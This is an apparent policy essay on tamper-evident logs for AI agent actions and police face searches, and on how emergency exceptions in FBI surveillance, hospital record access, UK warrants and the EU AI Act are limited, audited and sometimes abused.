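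Certificate Transparency uses both kinds of proof to protect websites. A site shows its identity with a certificate from a certification authority, and an authority that issues one to an impostor may never tell the real owner. Site owners can search public logs for certificates they didn't request. When a log accepts a certificate, its operator returns a signed receipt, committing to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time. If the log can't supply an inclusion proof after that time, the receipt is evidence that something went wrong.

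Browsers are eventually meant to reject certificates that are missing from the logs, which would give certificate authorities a strong reason to log them all. A court could similarly refuse face-match evidence that lacks an inclusion proof. Detectives would then want to log their searches, at least when they expected to use the results in court. But unlike site owners, who have a reason to read certificate logs, people whose faces the police have searched rarely know to ask.

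Someone has to ask for the proofs, because an owner who knows that nobody will check can tamper freely. Checking a random sample can be enough to catch an owner who alters the log often. If auditors have a 10% chance of spotting each alteration, independently of the others, an owner who makes one will probably escape detection, but an owner who makes 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of never being caught.

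### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods in a prototype for AI agents. Each time an agent acts, the recorder stores the following:

- the action the model proposed, and the command that actually ran;
- the rules the software checked, and any human approval;
- the result;
- the documents and data the agent had used;
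- the versions of its software;
- any other agent that had delegated the task.

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because its form varies between models. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch (100 entries in the main tests). It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's fingerprint to produce a new 32-byte fingerprint, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Only the new fingerprint and a pointer to the previous one go on the blockchain.

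The full system took about 48 microseconds per entry at the median, compared with 20 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes per entry instead of 272. Preparing and signing an anchor took longer, around 30 milliseconds, but this happened only once per batch and could run in the background. These delays are too short to excuse an agency for leaving a log unprotected in a surge.

The price depends on how often the owner submits an anchor. The estimates below use a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain.

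| Entries per anchor | Time exposed, at one entry a second | Cost per 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

Anchoring every 100 entries directly on Ethereum would cost $6,885. All these prices assume particular network fees and exchange rates, which can change quickly.

If an agency anchors its log after a set number of entries, the time it has to rewrite them depends on how quickly new ones come in. A police unit that runs 20 face searches a day would take five days to fill a batch of 100, and could rewrite any entry in the batch until then. In a surge of 200 searches a day, the batch would fill in half a day. A small unit should therefore anchor its log at fixed times, however few entries it has.

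Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry was linked to it. The Merkle trees caught those too, and there were no false alarms. But the simulated attacker did not rebuild the rest of the chain after changing an entry. A determined owner would, so the chain's 90% detection rate overstates the protection it gives. The test closest to what a dishonest owner would do used a second, internally valid version of the log, which only the full system, with anchors, detected.

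The perfect scores mostly confirm that the code does what the mathematics predicts. The main tests used made-up agent activity on one computer, and a speed check used 38 events from real coding agents. Nobody tried to beat the system in a live organisation. Few organisations seem close to using anything like it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems in which people can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, limit them to what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards.

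### What the fingerprints miss

All these methods protect existing entries, so a dishonest official may prefer to leave something out or lie from the start. The New York officers who covered their badge numbers, for example, did not need to alter a log afterwards.

| Gap | Why the fingerprints don't reveal it | Best remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use that nobody logged | There is no entry to check | Sequence numbers, and an independent count such as the supplier's bill | The use took place on another system |
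| A false entry | A lie has a valid fingerprint | Comparison with video, case files or witnesses | No other evidence exists |
| A missing end | The shorter chain is still valid | Regular heartbeat entries, and anchors at fixed times | A real power cut looks the same |
| Different versions for different people | Each version is valid by itself | Outside witnesses who compare fingerprints | Enough witnesses collude |

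Sequence numbers work best if the face-search server issues them, because the person who runs the log then can't reuse a number to hide a gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, another protection against missing entries. Special hardware could prove to an outsider that the software passing on an agent's commands is an unaltered copy of a published version that records every command. This would make it harder for an owner to switch off the recording, but the owner could still use a different tool.

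Anchors help somewhat against false entries. If an officer must type a reason before seeing the results, and the system sends an anchor outside the building a minute later, the officer can't adjust the reason to fit the results, but they can still lie in advance. A tamper-evident log would also have preserved the Chicago force reports that video contradicted. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often believe they have verified a log after doing only some of the checks. Software can routinely check that the operator hasn't altered the entries, but someone still has to look for wrongdoing in them.

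A heartbeat is an entry that the log writes at regular intervals even when nobody uses the tool. If the log writes one every minute, an owner who deletes the last 40 minutes must explain 40 missing heartbeats. The owner could also rewrite those 40 minutes with new heartbeats, unless an anchor had already been sent outside the building. Schneier and Kelsey's logs also end with a closing entry, so a log without one may have been cut short. An intruder can't move the closing entry to an earlier point because the machine has erased the key for that point.

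Suppose a ministry shows parliament a log with 600 searches and shows its inspector one with 1,000. Both logs can pass every test until someone compares their fingerprints. Laurie and colleagues admit that Certificate Transparency doesn't solve this by itself, so its users have to trust each log's operator. According to the software engineer Valsorda, newer systems have stronger protection. They use outside witnesses, who each remember the last fingerprint they signed. *tlog cosignature* defines a witness's signature as a statement that the witness has checked that the log's versions are consistent.

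transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* recommends requiring signatures from a minimum number of witnesses in a fixed group. If there are five witnesses and a log needs four signatures, any two sets of four share at least three witnesses. The ministry would have to corrupt three of them to get both versions signed. If it needed only three signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough.

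### Publishing fingerprints and keeping contents secret

Witnesses do not read the entries, so an agency can give them fingerprints of a secret log as long as it prevents anyone from guessing the entries. If an entry contained only a case number, anyone with its fingerprint could hash every possible case number until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it makes this impractical.

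The timing of anchors can also reveal how fast a log is growing. If an army published an anchor on a public blockchain after every 100 log entries, an enemy could count the anchors and see that planners were unusually busy the night before an offensive. Publishing anchors at fixed times would hide the pace, unless they included the size of the log, as Certificate Transparency's signed fingerprints do.

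The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key. An inspector investigating three entries out of 1,000 receives three keys and can't use them to work out the others. The inspector can still check that each entry matches the public fingerprint. But the owner controls the keys and can refuse to hand them over. And if a court forces the owner to surrender the master key for a batch, every entry in that batch can be decrypted.

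Secret surveillance presents a similar difficulty, because US courts often seal their surveillance orders and can bar technology companies from telling the users concerned. One judge suggested publishing a cover sheet with a few facts about each case. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic system designed for these courts. Judges, investigators and companies publish fingerprints of their actions, along with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For instance, investigators might prove, without naming the target, that every request to a company matched a judge's order. The system can also add up national totals while each court keeps its own figures secret.

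Such a proof would not show that the judge was right to sign the order. Tests showed that the system could handle the workload of the federal courts, so computing speed does not seem to be an obstacle. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that in 2018 the system's designers were still exploring whether to build a prototype with individual judges.

### Who should hold them in wartime

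Fingerprints and contents need different holders in a war. A well-made fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, so an army can send copies to several places, such as a court, the legislature's audit office and an ally. None of them should depend on the army for money or staff. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme lost most of its people within about a year, and a fingerprint held by an office like that could disappear with it. Keeping copies in different places also makes it harder for an enemy to destroy them all.

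The contents need more protection, because an enemy could use them. But if the army has the only copy, it can lose or destroy the contents, leaving the anchor to prove only that a log existed. An encrypted copy should therefore go to an outside body with secure storage. Schneier and Kelsey suggest splitting a log's secret key among several machines so that any sufficiently large group can recover it. An army might split the key among people instead, giving shares to five cleared officials in different institutions and requiring three to open the log. No single official could leak the contents, and the log would stay readable if two shares were lost.

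*Checkpointed Local Log* (Mih, 2026) proposes a standard for logs that stay with their operator, who sends signed fingerprints to an outside witness. Units at the front may have no network for days, but a courier could carry the fingerprints. Schneier and Kelsey describe how to register a new log over a voice line by reading out 22 digits, 20 of them from a fingerprint. A unit could send later fingerprints the same way.

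However, a 20-digit fingerprint is too short to stop a dishonest owner. Someone who can prepare two versions of a log in advance would need only about ten billion attempts to find a pair with the same 20 digits, which is easy for a modern computer. A full SHA-256 fingerprint has up to 78 digits and takes about a minute to read aloud, so a unit that has time should read out all of it.

When two units make contact, each can also write the other's latest fingerprint into its own log. Anyone who then wanted to rewrite one unit's log would also have to rewrite the logs of the units it had met, and of the units those had met in turn. A headquarters that controlled every log could still do this until a fingerprint reached someone outside the army.

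## Do emergency exceptions stay exceptional?

Even a tamper-evident log doesn't help if a rule lets people skip the entry. Supporters of the fourth view accept such a rule in an emergency because they expect someone to complete the record afterwards. The FBI, hospitals and the British government have worked with exceptions or delayed checks for years, so their experience offers a test of that expectation.

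### The FBI's exigent letters

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI arranged for a phone company's fraud analyst to work in its New York office and help trace the hijackers' calls. At first, agents gave the analyst grand jury subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. Then they began to hand over "exigent letters" instead, which promised a subpoena later. Glenn Fine, the inspector general of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), which oversees the FBI, told Congress what became of those promises (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, 2010).

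In 2003 several of the New York staff moved to a new unit at FBI headquarters and brought the practice with them. Employees of three phone companies worked in the unit's office, where they could search their companies' databases on request. Between March 2003 and November 2006 the unit issued at least 722 exigent letters requesting records on more than 2,000 phone numbers.

Most of the letters cited "exigent circumstances" and stated that subpoenas had already gone to the US Attorney's Office, which would serve them "as expeditiously as possible". In most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena. Many of the letters were also sent when there was no emergency, though Fine did not say how many. An exact count would be difficult because staff did not write down why they needed the records.

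The FBI's usual tool was the national security letter, which needs no judge but does need a written justification, a lawyer's review and a senior official's signature. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), an FBI unit replaced a four-step approval process with one step, in which its own supervisors and analysts signed the requests. Federal law already let phone companies volunteer records in certain emergencies, but many of the exigent letters did not meet that law's conditions. When investigators asked an FBI lawyer in July 2006 for the legal basis, the lawyer conceded that no statute on national security letters specifically addressed emergencies, but believed there was an exception "where we think it's absolutely necessary", the Inspector General reported.

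Staff soon stopped sending even the letters and asked for records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone, in person or on sticky notes. In a "sneak peek", a phone company employee looked up a number and described the records to the agent, or let the agent read the screen. One senior FBI official compared this to "having the ATM in your living room". Agents also used sneak peeks in leak and fugitive investigations that did not qualify as emergencies.

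The same could happen with AI if a supplier's engineers work inside an agency. An officer could ask an engineer to run a face search, and the log would show only the engineer's user account.

Lack of time explains some of this, because the FBI dealt with hundreds of threats a year and used some of the letters to assess very serious ones. But 722 letters in under four years is about four a week, which should have left time to request the subpoenas. Some staff told Fine they thought a colleague had approved the letters, some said they had inherited the practice, and some pointed out that the phone companies accepted them. Of the 29 employees interviewed about their background, 27 had little or no experience with national security letters before joining the unit.

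### Eleven letters to cover the rest

The legal paperwork often came late or not at all. In one case described by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General in 2010, an agent promised the paperwork by the end of the next business day, but the FBI's national security letter was dated more than two months after a court issued a surveillance order in the case.

FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and did not stop it. In 2006, after the inspector general began asking questions, FBI officials issued three "blanket" national security letters to cover earlier requests. They later issued eight more, for over 1,500 numbers. The law does not allow retroactive letters, and none of the 11 mentioned that the FBI already had the records, in some cases for more than three years. Anyone who read only these letters would have thought that the FBI had sent them before receiving the records.

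Some of the errors reached the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance in secret. Fine's office checked 37 applications to the court and found five misstatements, in four sworn declarations, about how the FBI had obtained phone records. DOJ concluded that the errors would not have changed the court's decisions, but reported them anyway.

The practice ended after the DOJ Office of the Inspector General exposed it in March 2007 in its *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters*. The FBI banned exigent letters, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out. It also reviewed the records it had collected and deleted those for nearly 20% of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

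Fine considered this clean-up reasonable, so a late review can correct some mistakes. But this one began only because of an outside investigation, and by then the FBI had held some of the records for years. In one leak investigation, reporters' phone records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years before investigators discovered that agents had obtained them improperly.

The FBI later argued that phone companies could have volunteered some of the records even without an emergency, and DOJ lawyers agreed. Nobody had relied on that argument when requesting the records. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show why staff made the requests, because they never wrote down their reasons.

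### Searches after the protests and the Capitol attack

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. FBI staff can search part of this collection for an American's name only if they have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime.

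The FBI broke that rule during two domestic crises. In June 2020 it searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests after George Floyd's murder, according to The Record's *FBI misused controversial surveillance tool to investigate Jan. 6 protesters*. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, one employee ran 23,132 searches on presumed Americans to look for foreign influence, though there was no sign of any. According to Anchorage Daily News (2023), the court noted that these searches gave nobody access to raw Section 702 information. PBS reports that an analyst ran 13 more searches on people suspected of taking part in the attack.

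The ordinary rules applied to these searches, not an emergency exception. The searches test whether auditors can fix problems afterwards when nobody has to approve a search in advance. The system had recorded the search terms, so DOJ's auditors could find the improper searches and report them to the court. But The Record reports that the audits came months later, when analysts struggled to recall the specifics.

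In 2018, the FISA Court criticised the FBI for not requiring written reasons for searches on Americans, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) already did. The FBI then let staff choose a reason from a menu. In an order on the FBI's violations, the FISA Court (2021) objected that staff were picking "broad, categorical justifications" where the rules required an explanation specific to the case.

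*The Record* reports roughly 300,000 improper FBI searches between 2020 and early 2021, while The Nation's *The FBI Is Back to Its Old Habits* quotes a judge's figure of more than 278,000 over an unspecified period. These totals are a poor measure of how many bad decisions were made. FBI software let a user search for thousands of names at once with a single justification, so one analyst's mistake could add thousands to the count.

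### Writing the reason before the search

The FBI and Congress tightened the rules in stages, described in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025):

- Summer 2021: searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include them, and a lawyer must approve any batch of 100 or more.
- Autumn 2021: users must explain a search on an American in their own words before they see the results.
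- September 2023: users must write the explanation before they run the search, and a lawyer must approve every batch.
- April 2024: a new law requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search on an American, and DOJ to audit each one within 180 days.

Under the 2024 law's emergency exception, staff who reasonably believe that a search could help prevent death or serious injury may run it without approval, but they must still write down the reason first. Writing a sentence or two takes much less time than finding a lawyer at night.

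In the first year under this law, DOJ auditors found that 127 of 9,089 searches on Americans (1.4%) broke the rules. Fifty involved typing errors or searches that were too broad, mostly because the user forgot to apply an agreed filter. Another 49 lacked a lawyer's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months. Only 18 lacked a good enough factual basis.

In three more cases, the search was justified but the written reason was inadequate, and all three users had relied on the emergency exception. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with people writing less carefully in a hurry. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives the government's most recent compliance figure, which is slightly higher at 98.9%.

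The new safeguards may also have had a cost. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the board's staff wrote, gives the number of search terms for Americans that the FBI used each year:

| Year | Search terms for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

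DOJ suggested that long forms, repeated audits and fear of discipline might be discouraging staff from running searches. Some officials worry that the FBI will miss a threat because someone didn't run a search. This is the best evidence in these cases for the fourth view, but it is weak, because neither the FBI nor DOJ has systematically studied the decline. The number of searches would also fall if staff had stopped running pointless ones.

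### A filter that nobody counted

The compliance figures cover only the searches that the FBI identified as searches on Americans. Since 2014, its main system had also included a filter that let users pick one person from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. In August 2024, DOJ reviewers asked whether each use of the filter was a search. In February 2025 they decided that it was, and the FBI switched the filter off until it could log each use and ask for a reason.

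Nobody can now find out how often staff used the filter before then, so the FBI's completeness rate for those years is unknown.

Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the filter probably posed minimal risk to privacy, because it nearly always showed messages that the user's first search had already found. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) objects that the FBI recorded no reasons for these searches and nobody audited them, so the reported rise in compliance "cannot be taken at face value". Both points are reasonable, because the filter probably exposed few extra messages but left auditors no way to learn why someone had singled out a particular American.

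The problem may not be over. In March 2026 the surveillance court issued an opinion that is still classified. According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the court found that the FBI had been using a similar filter and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer them. If these reports are correct, the official figures for 2025 are also incomplete.

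### Expiry dates that did not end the power

Section 702 grew out of an emergency measure. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the collection of certain foreign intelligence without Congress's approval. In August 2007 Congress passed a temporary law that would expire after 180 days. In 2008 it replaced that law with Section 702, which was set to last five years, and it renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

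Congress finally let FISA Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the FISA court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until the certification expires. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) describes a plan to revive the law through the annual defence bill.

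The expiry dates did have some effect, because they forced Congress to review the programme. Congress renewed the law without changes in 2012, but in 2018 it required separate rules for searches, and in 2024 it added the audits and required approval before each search. The 2024 law also set an expiry date for the audits. DOJ's duty to check every search would end on 20 April 2026 at the latest, although DOJ could choose to continue.

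### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospitals usually limit which patient records each employee can open. A limit without exceptions could kill a patient who arrives unconscious, because the doctor on duty might not be able to see the patient's allergies. Many systems therefore let staff override the limit, which hospitals call "breaking the glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm. The user typically gives a reason, and the software logs the access for later review.

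*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined how Norwegian hospital staff used such an override. In a single month, staff used it to open the records of more than half of the patients in the study, and over 40% of users used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the override was used too often to count as an exception. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or came from a preset list.

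Patients move between wards and see specialists at short notice, so the ordinary limits probably did not fit the work, and the overrides do not mean that the staff were snooping. The exception became routine without any crisis, and misuse would have been hard to find among so many harmless overrides. A hospital like this would need to change the limits so that staff could do ordinary work without the override, and punishing people who use it would not help much.

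Software can do part of the later review. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) matched record accesses at a Michigan hospital system with other hospital data, such as appointments, and could explain most of the accesses automatically. A reviewer could then concentrate on the rest. Police could check the case numbers on face searches the same way, but only if officers recorded them.

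### Urgent warrants in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 usually requires a minister to issue a warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, to approve it before an intelligence agency can intercept someone's communications.

In an urgent case, the minister can issue a warrant without a commissioner's prior approval. A commissioner then has three working days after the day of issue to decide whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, nobody can renew it, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it has collected. Even an approved urgent warrant expires after the fifth working day unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval.

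Because the Act counts working days, a warrant issued on a Friday could run until the following Wednesday before a commissioner decides. Five days is a long time for the person under surveillance, but far shorter than the three years the FBI took to cover some of its phone records.

The legal text is evidence only of how Parliament meant the exception to work. The deadlines would give people little protection if ministers called most warrants urgent or commissioners approved them without reading them properly.

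### Comparing the four exceptions

| Exception | Who decides | Deadline | Who checks | If the paperwork never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exigent letters | An FBI supervisor or analyst | None fixed | Nobody, until the inspector general investigated | The FBI kept the records |
| Emergency searches under Section 702, from 2024 | The person searching | Reason before the search, audit within 180 days | DOJ lawyers and FBI auditors | They report a breach, and the user may lose access |
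| Breaking the glass | The member of staff | Often none | The hospital, if it has time | Usually nothing |
| UK urgent warrants | A minister | Three working days | A judicial commissioner | The warrant expires |

The exigent letters had the weakest safeguards and the worst documented outcome. The same small unit declared the emergency, signed the letter and was responsible for the missing subpoena, and it lost nothing if it forgot. Delay helped the FBI, but under the British rules it hurts the agency, which has to get its paperwork to a commissioner if it wants to keep listening.

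These cases differ too much to establish that the expiry rule matters most. A minister signs each British warrant, while thousands of hospital staff can use break-the-glass access. Some of the FBI's improvement after 2021 may also have come from training and closer court scrutiny, since compliance was already rising before Congress acted in 2024.

Expiry also works better for continuing surveillance than for a single search. If a warrant lapses on the fifth day, the agency has to stop listening. A face search is over in seconds, and the officer will still know the name after the authority to search expires. An agency could still delete the result and refuse to use it as evidence, but by then the officer may already have knocked on somebody's door.

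## How current AI rules handle emergencies, and how exceptions could be limited

Several AI laws and policies already make exceptions for emergencies. Most let officials skip or postpone an approval, test or certificate, but they differ in the records they still require.

### Live face recognition in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using live face recognition and similar systems in public places, with three exceptions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. Police may use these systems to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, the country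 must have passed a law that allows it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

In an urgent case, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that police should keep urgent use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not request approval earlier.

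The 24-hour limit applies only to the request for approval. Article 5 sets no deadline for the answer, so unless national law sets one, police could keep scanning a crowd while they wait. The article's duty to delete the data also applies only if approval is refused. If police never ask for approval, the use is illegal, but nobody will order them to stop until somebody notices.

A regulator might notice a missing request, because even in an urgent case police have to report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. If police report 40 uses and the courts have requests covering only 31, police need to explain the other nine. This check would miss any use that police hid from everyone. The regulators also send the Commission yearly reports, which include the number of requests that judges and authorities decided and the results.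 The Commission then publishes combined figures.

Deletion protects the people police scanned, but it also destroys evidence. If a judge refuses to approve a scan of 20,000 people at a railway station, the same recital of the EU AI Act specifies that police must delete what the system captured and the results it produced, but not material they lawfully acquired under another law. A traveller stopped because of a false match would then struggle to prove why they were stopped. Article 5 doesn't specify whether police must delete the log too. They could keep the time, the user's account and the number of alerts without keeping anyone's facial data, and national laws could require this. The Act's ordinary logging duties don't apply until December 2027.

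The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the rules on urgent use. The bans it added to Article 5 concern AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material.

### Using a system before it is certified

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet its requirements, before anyone sells or uses them. Article 46 lets a national regulator permit a system's use for a limited period before that check is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without the regulator's permission and request it "during or after the use". They must do so "without undue delay", but Article 46 does not specify a number of hours.

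If the regulator refuses, the agency must stop and discard the results. The regulator can agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's main technical requirements, which include automatic logging. Article 46 therefore still requires logging, although it waives the certificate. But an agency might use a tool for weeks before the regulator examines it, and if the tool could not log, those weeks would have no automatic record.

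The regulator must tell the Commission and the other member states about each authorisation it issues, leaving out sensitive police data. The authorisation counts as justified if none of them objects within 15 days. The regulator does not have to tell them about refusals, although a run of refusals would be a useful warning that an agency was abusing the exception.

Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has had nothing to exempt so far because this year's amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems.

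### The military exclusion

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs it. This exclusion is permanent, so nobody has to declare an emergency or request approval. The Act requires no records for these uses, though an army may still have to keep them under its own rules or national law.

If an army lent its face-recognition system to detectives investigating burglaries, the Act should apply, because that use isn't military. A riot that the government calls a threat to national security is a harder case, because the Act doesn't define national security and a government that wanted to avoid the paperwork would have a reason to use the label.

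### Waivers for US civilian agencies

The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), sets the safeguards that ICE had not finished for Mobile Fortify. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them for a particular system after concluding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Neither ground requires an emergency, but the second would be easiest to argue in a crisis.

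Chief AI officers cannot delegate the decision to grant a waiver. They must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, with the justification and evidence, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, where the law allows, or state that it has none.

These requirements are fairly strong, but the resulting records describe the waiver rather than the uses. The safeguards call for "proper system and use documentation", which is less than a log of every use, so an agency could follow the memorandum and still be unable to identify who ran a particular search.

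A waiver also takes more paperwork than being late with the safeguards. ICE listed Mobile Fortify's safeguards as "in-progress", which did not require a written determination or a report to the budget office. That option should have ended with the April 2026 deadline.

The memorandum replaced a 2024 version from the Biden administration, which also had clear waiver processes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The newer memorandum does not cover national security systems, including military targeting software such as Maven.

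### Autonomous weapons and urgent military need

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Some of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which described the policy as current in March. The directive does not let the deputy secretary waive the separate legal review, so a lawyer's assessment should still take place.

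Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, calls the waiver a significant loophole. The public doesn't know how often the Pentagon has used it. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver. A yearly count of waivers would show which explanation is right without naming any weapon.

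A legislative provision summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of each of these waivers. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It can include a classified annex, so the public might learn little from it.

The waiver covers the approval of a weapon, not each attack, and it does not permit anyone to switch off the weapon's logs. But officials who skip the review miss a chance to check whether the weapon keeps adequate logs. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve, as Maven does, would probably not need this review even without a waiver.

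### Seven limits on an exception

The table gives one way to write an emergency exception for police face searches, along with the closest existing rule for each limit.

| Limit | Possible rule for police face searches | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | A specific threat to life that may happen before a judge can answer | The three purposes in Article 5 |
| Named approver | A duty superintendent who is not running the search | The US deputy secretary of defense, for weapons |
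| Narrow scope | One incident and one list of wanted people | Article 5's limits on time, place and people |
| Automatic expiry | Permission ends after 48 hours unless a judge extends it | UK urgent warrants |
| Minimum record | Account, time, incident number and a short reason, before the results appear | Emergency searches under Section 702 |
| Published counts | Monthly totals of emergency searches, refusals and late requests | The Commission's yearly figures under Article 5 |
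| Consequence for missing paperwork | The unit loses emergency access and cannot use the result in court | Deletion after a refusal under Article 5 |

The trigger for an exception should describe a danger, not just use the word "urgent", because almost any police work can seem urgent to the person doing it. The approver's name matters most when something goes wrong. Staff who used the FBI's exigent letters could each believe that a colleague had approved the letters.

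The minimum record has to stay very short, or officers will have a good argument for skipping it. The software can fill in the account and the time, so the officer only has to enter an incident number and pick a reason.

Published counts need a clear definition of a use. A police force that scans 20,000 people at a station could count that as one use or as 20,000. It should publish both the number of operations and the number of people scanned, because otherwise it could hide a large increase in scanning by running fewer, bigger operations.

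The unit that benefits from an emergency exception should face the consequence when the paperwork is missing. Losing emergency access for a month would matter more than deleting a name the officer has already read, and it would give a supervisor a reason to make sure the paperwork is completed.

### Six hundred uses a day

Suppose a force runs 600 emergency searches a day and its reviewers can read 50. The backlog grows by 550 a day and reaches 3,850 after a week. If the emergency ended that night, the reviewers would need another 77 days to catch up.

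A deadline doesn't solve this. If the law requires someone to review every search within three days, reviewers who work through the searches in order will still need 12 days for the first day's searches alone. They will review the first 150 on time and every search after that late.

The law therefore has to specify what happens to searches that nobody has reviewed by the deadline. Approving them automatically clears the backlog on paper, but most of the searches are then approved unread. Article 46 has a mild version of this rule. Under it, an authorisation stands if nobody objects within 15 days, but a regulator has already examined the system. If unreviewed searches are refused instead, the force has to discard the results of about 550 searches a day, including many that were justified.

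A cap prevents most of the backlog. Suppose the force may have no more than 150 unreviewed emergency searches at any time, which is three days' work for its reviewers. Because they clear 50 a day, the force can run 200 searches on the first day and 50 on each day after that.

| Rule | Emergency searches in a week | Reviewed | Still unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day deadline, no cap | 4,200 | 350 | 3,850 |
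| Cap of 150 unreviewed searches | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| No cap, 12 times as many reviewers | 4,200 | 4,200 | 0 |

Under the cap, the force needs advance approval for the other 3,700 searches. The cap should rise with the number of reviewers, so a police chief who wants more emergency searches has to pay for more people to check them. Managers could cheat by telling reviewers to approve searches without checking them properly, so someone outside the force should recheck a sample.

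A police force that treats 600 searches a day as emergencies has probably also set its threshold for an emergency too low. If most of these searches turn out to be for ordinary robbery cases, the remedy is to make the ordinary procedure faster.

### Do sunset clauses end powers?

An expiry date can apply to one use of a power or to the law that grants it. A date in the law is called a sunset clause, and such clauses have a mixed record:

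- Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It was meant to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until permanent legislation took over in 2000.
- The US Patriot Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the others, which the NSA had used to collect phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020, but the FBI could still use it in investigations that were already open.
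- Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years, as planned.

The coronavirus powers may have ended on time because the worst of the pandemic had visibly passed and many people wanted the restrictions gone. Terrorism has no such end point, and few voters notice surveillance. These laws are famous rather than randomly chosen, and none can be compared with an identical law that had no expiry date. A sunset clause may even help keep a power in force, if legislators accept a broader power because it is temporary and then renew it out of habit.

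Even when a sunset clause doesn't end a power, it can force legislators to reconsider it, as happened with Section 702.

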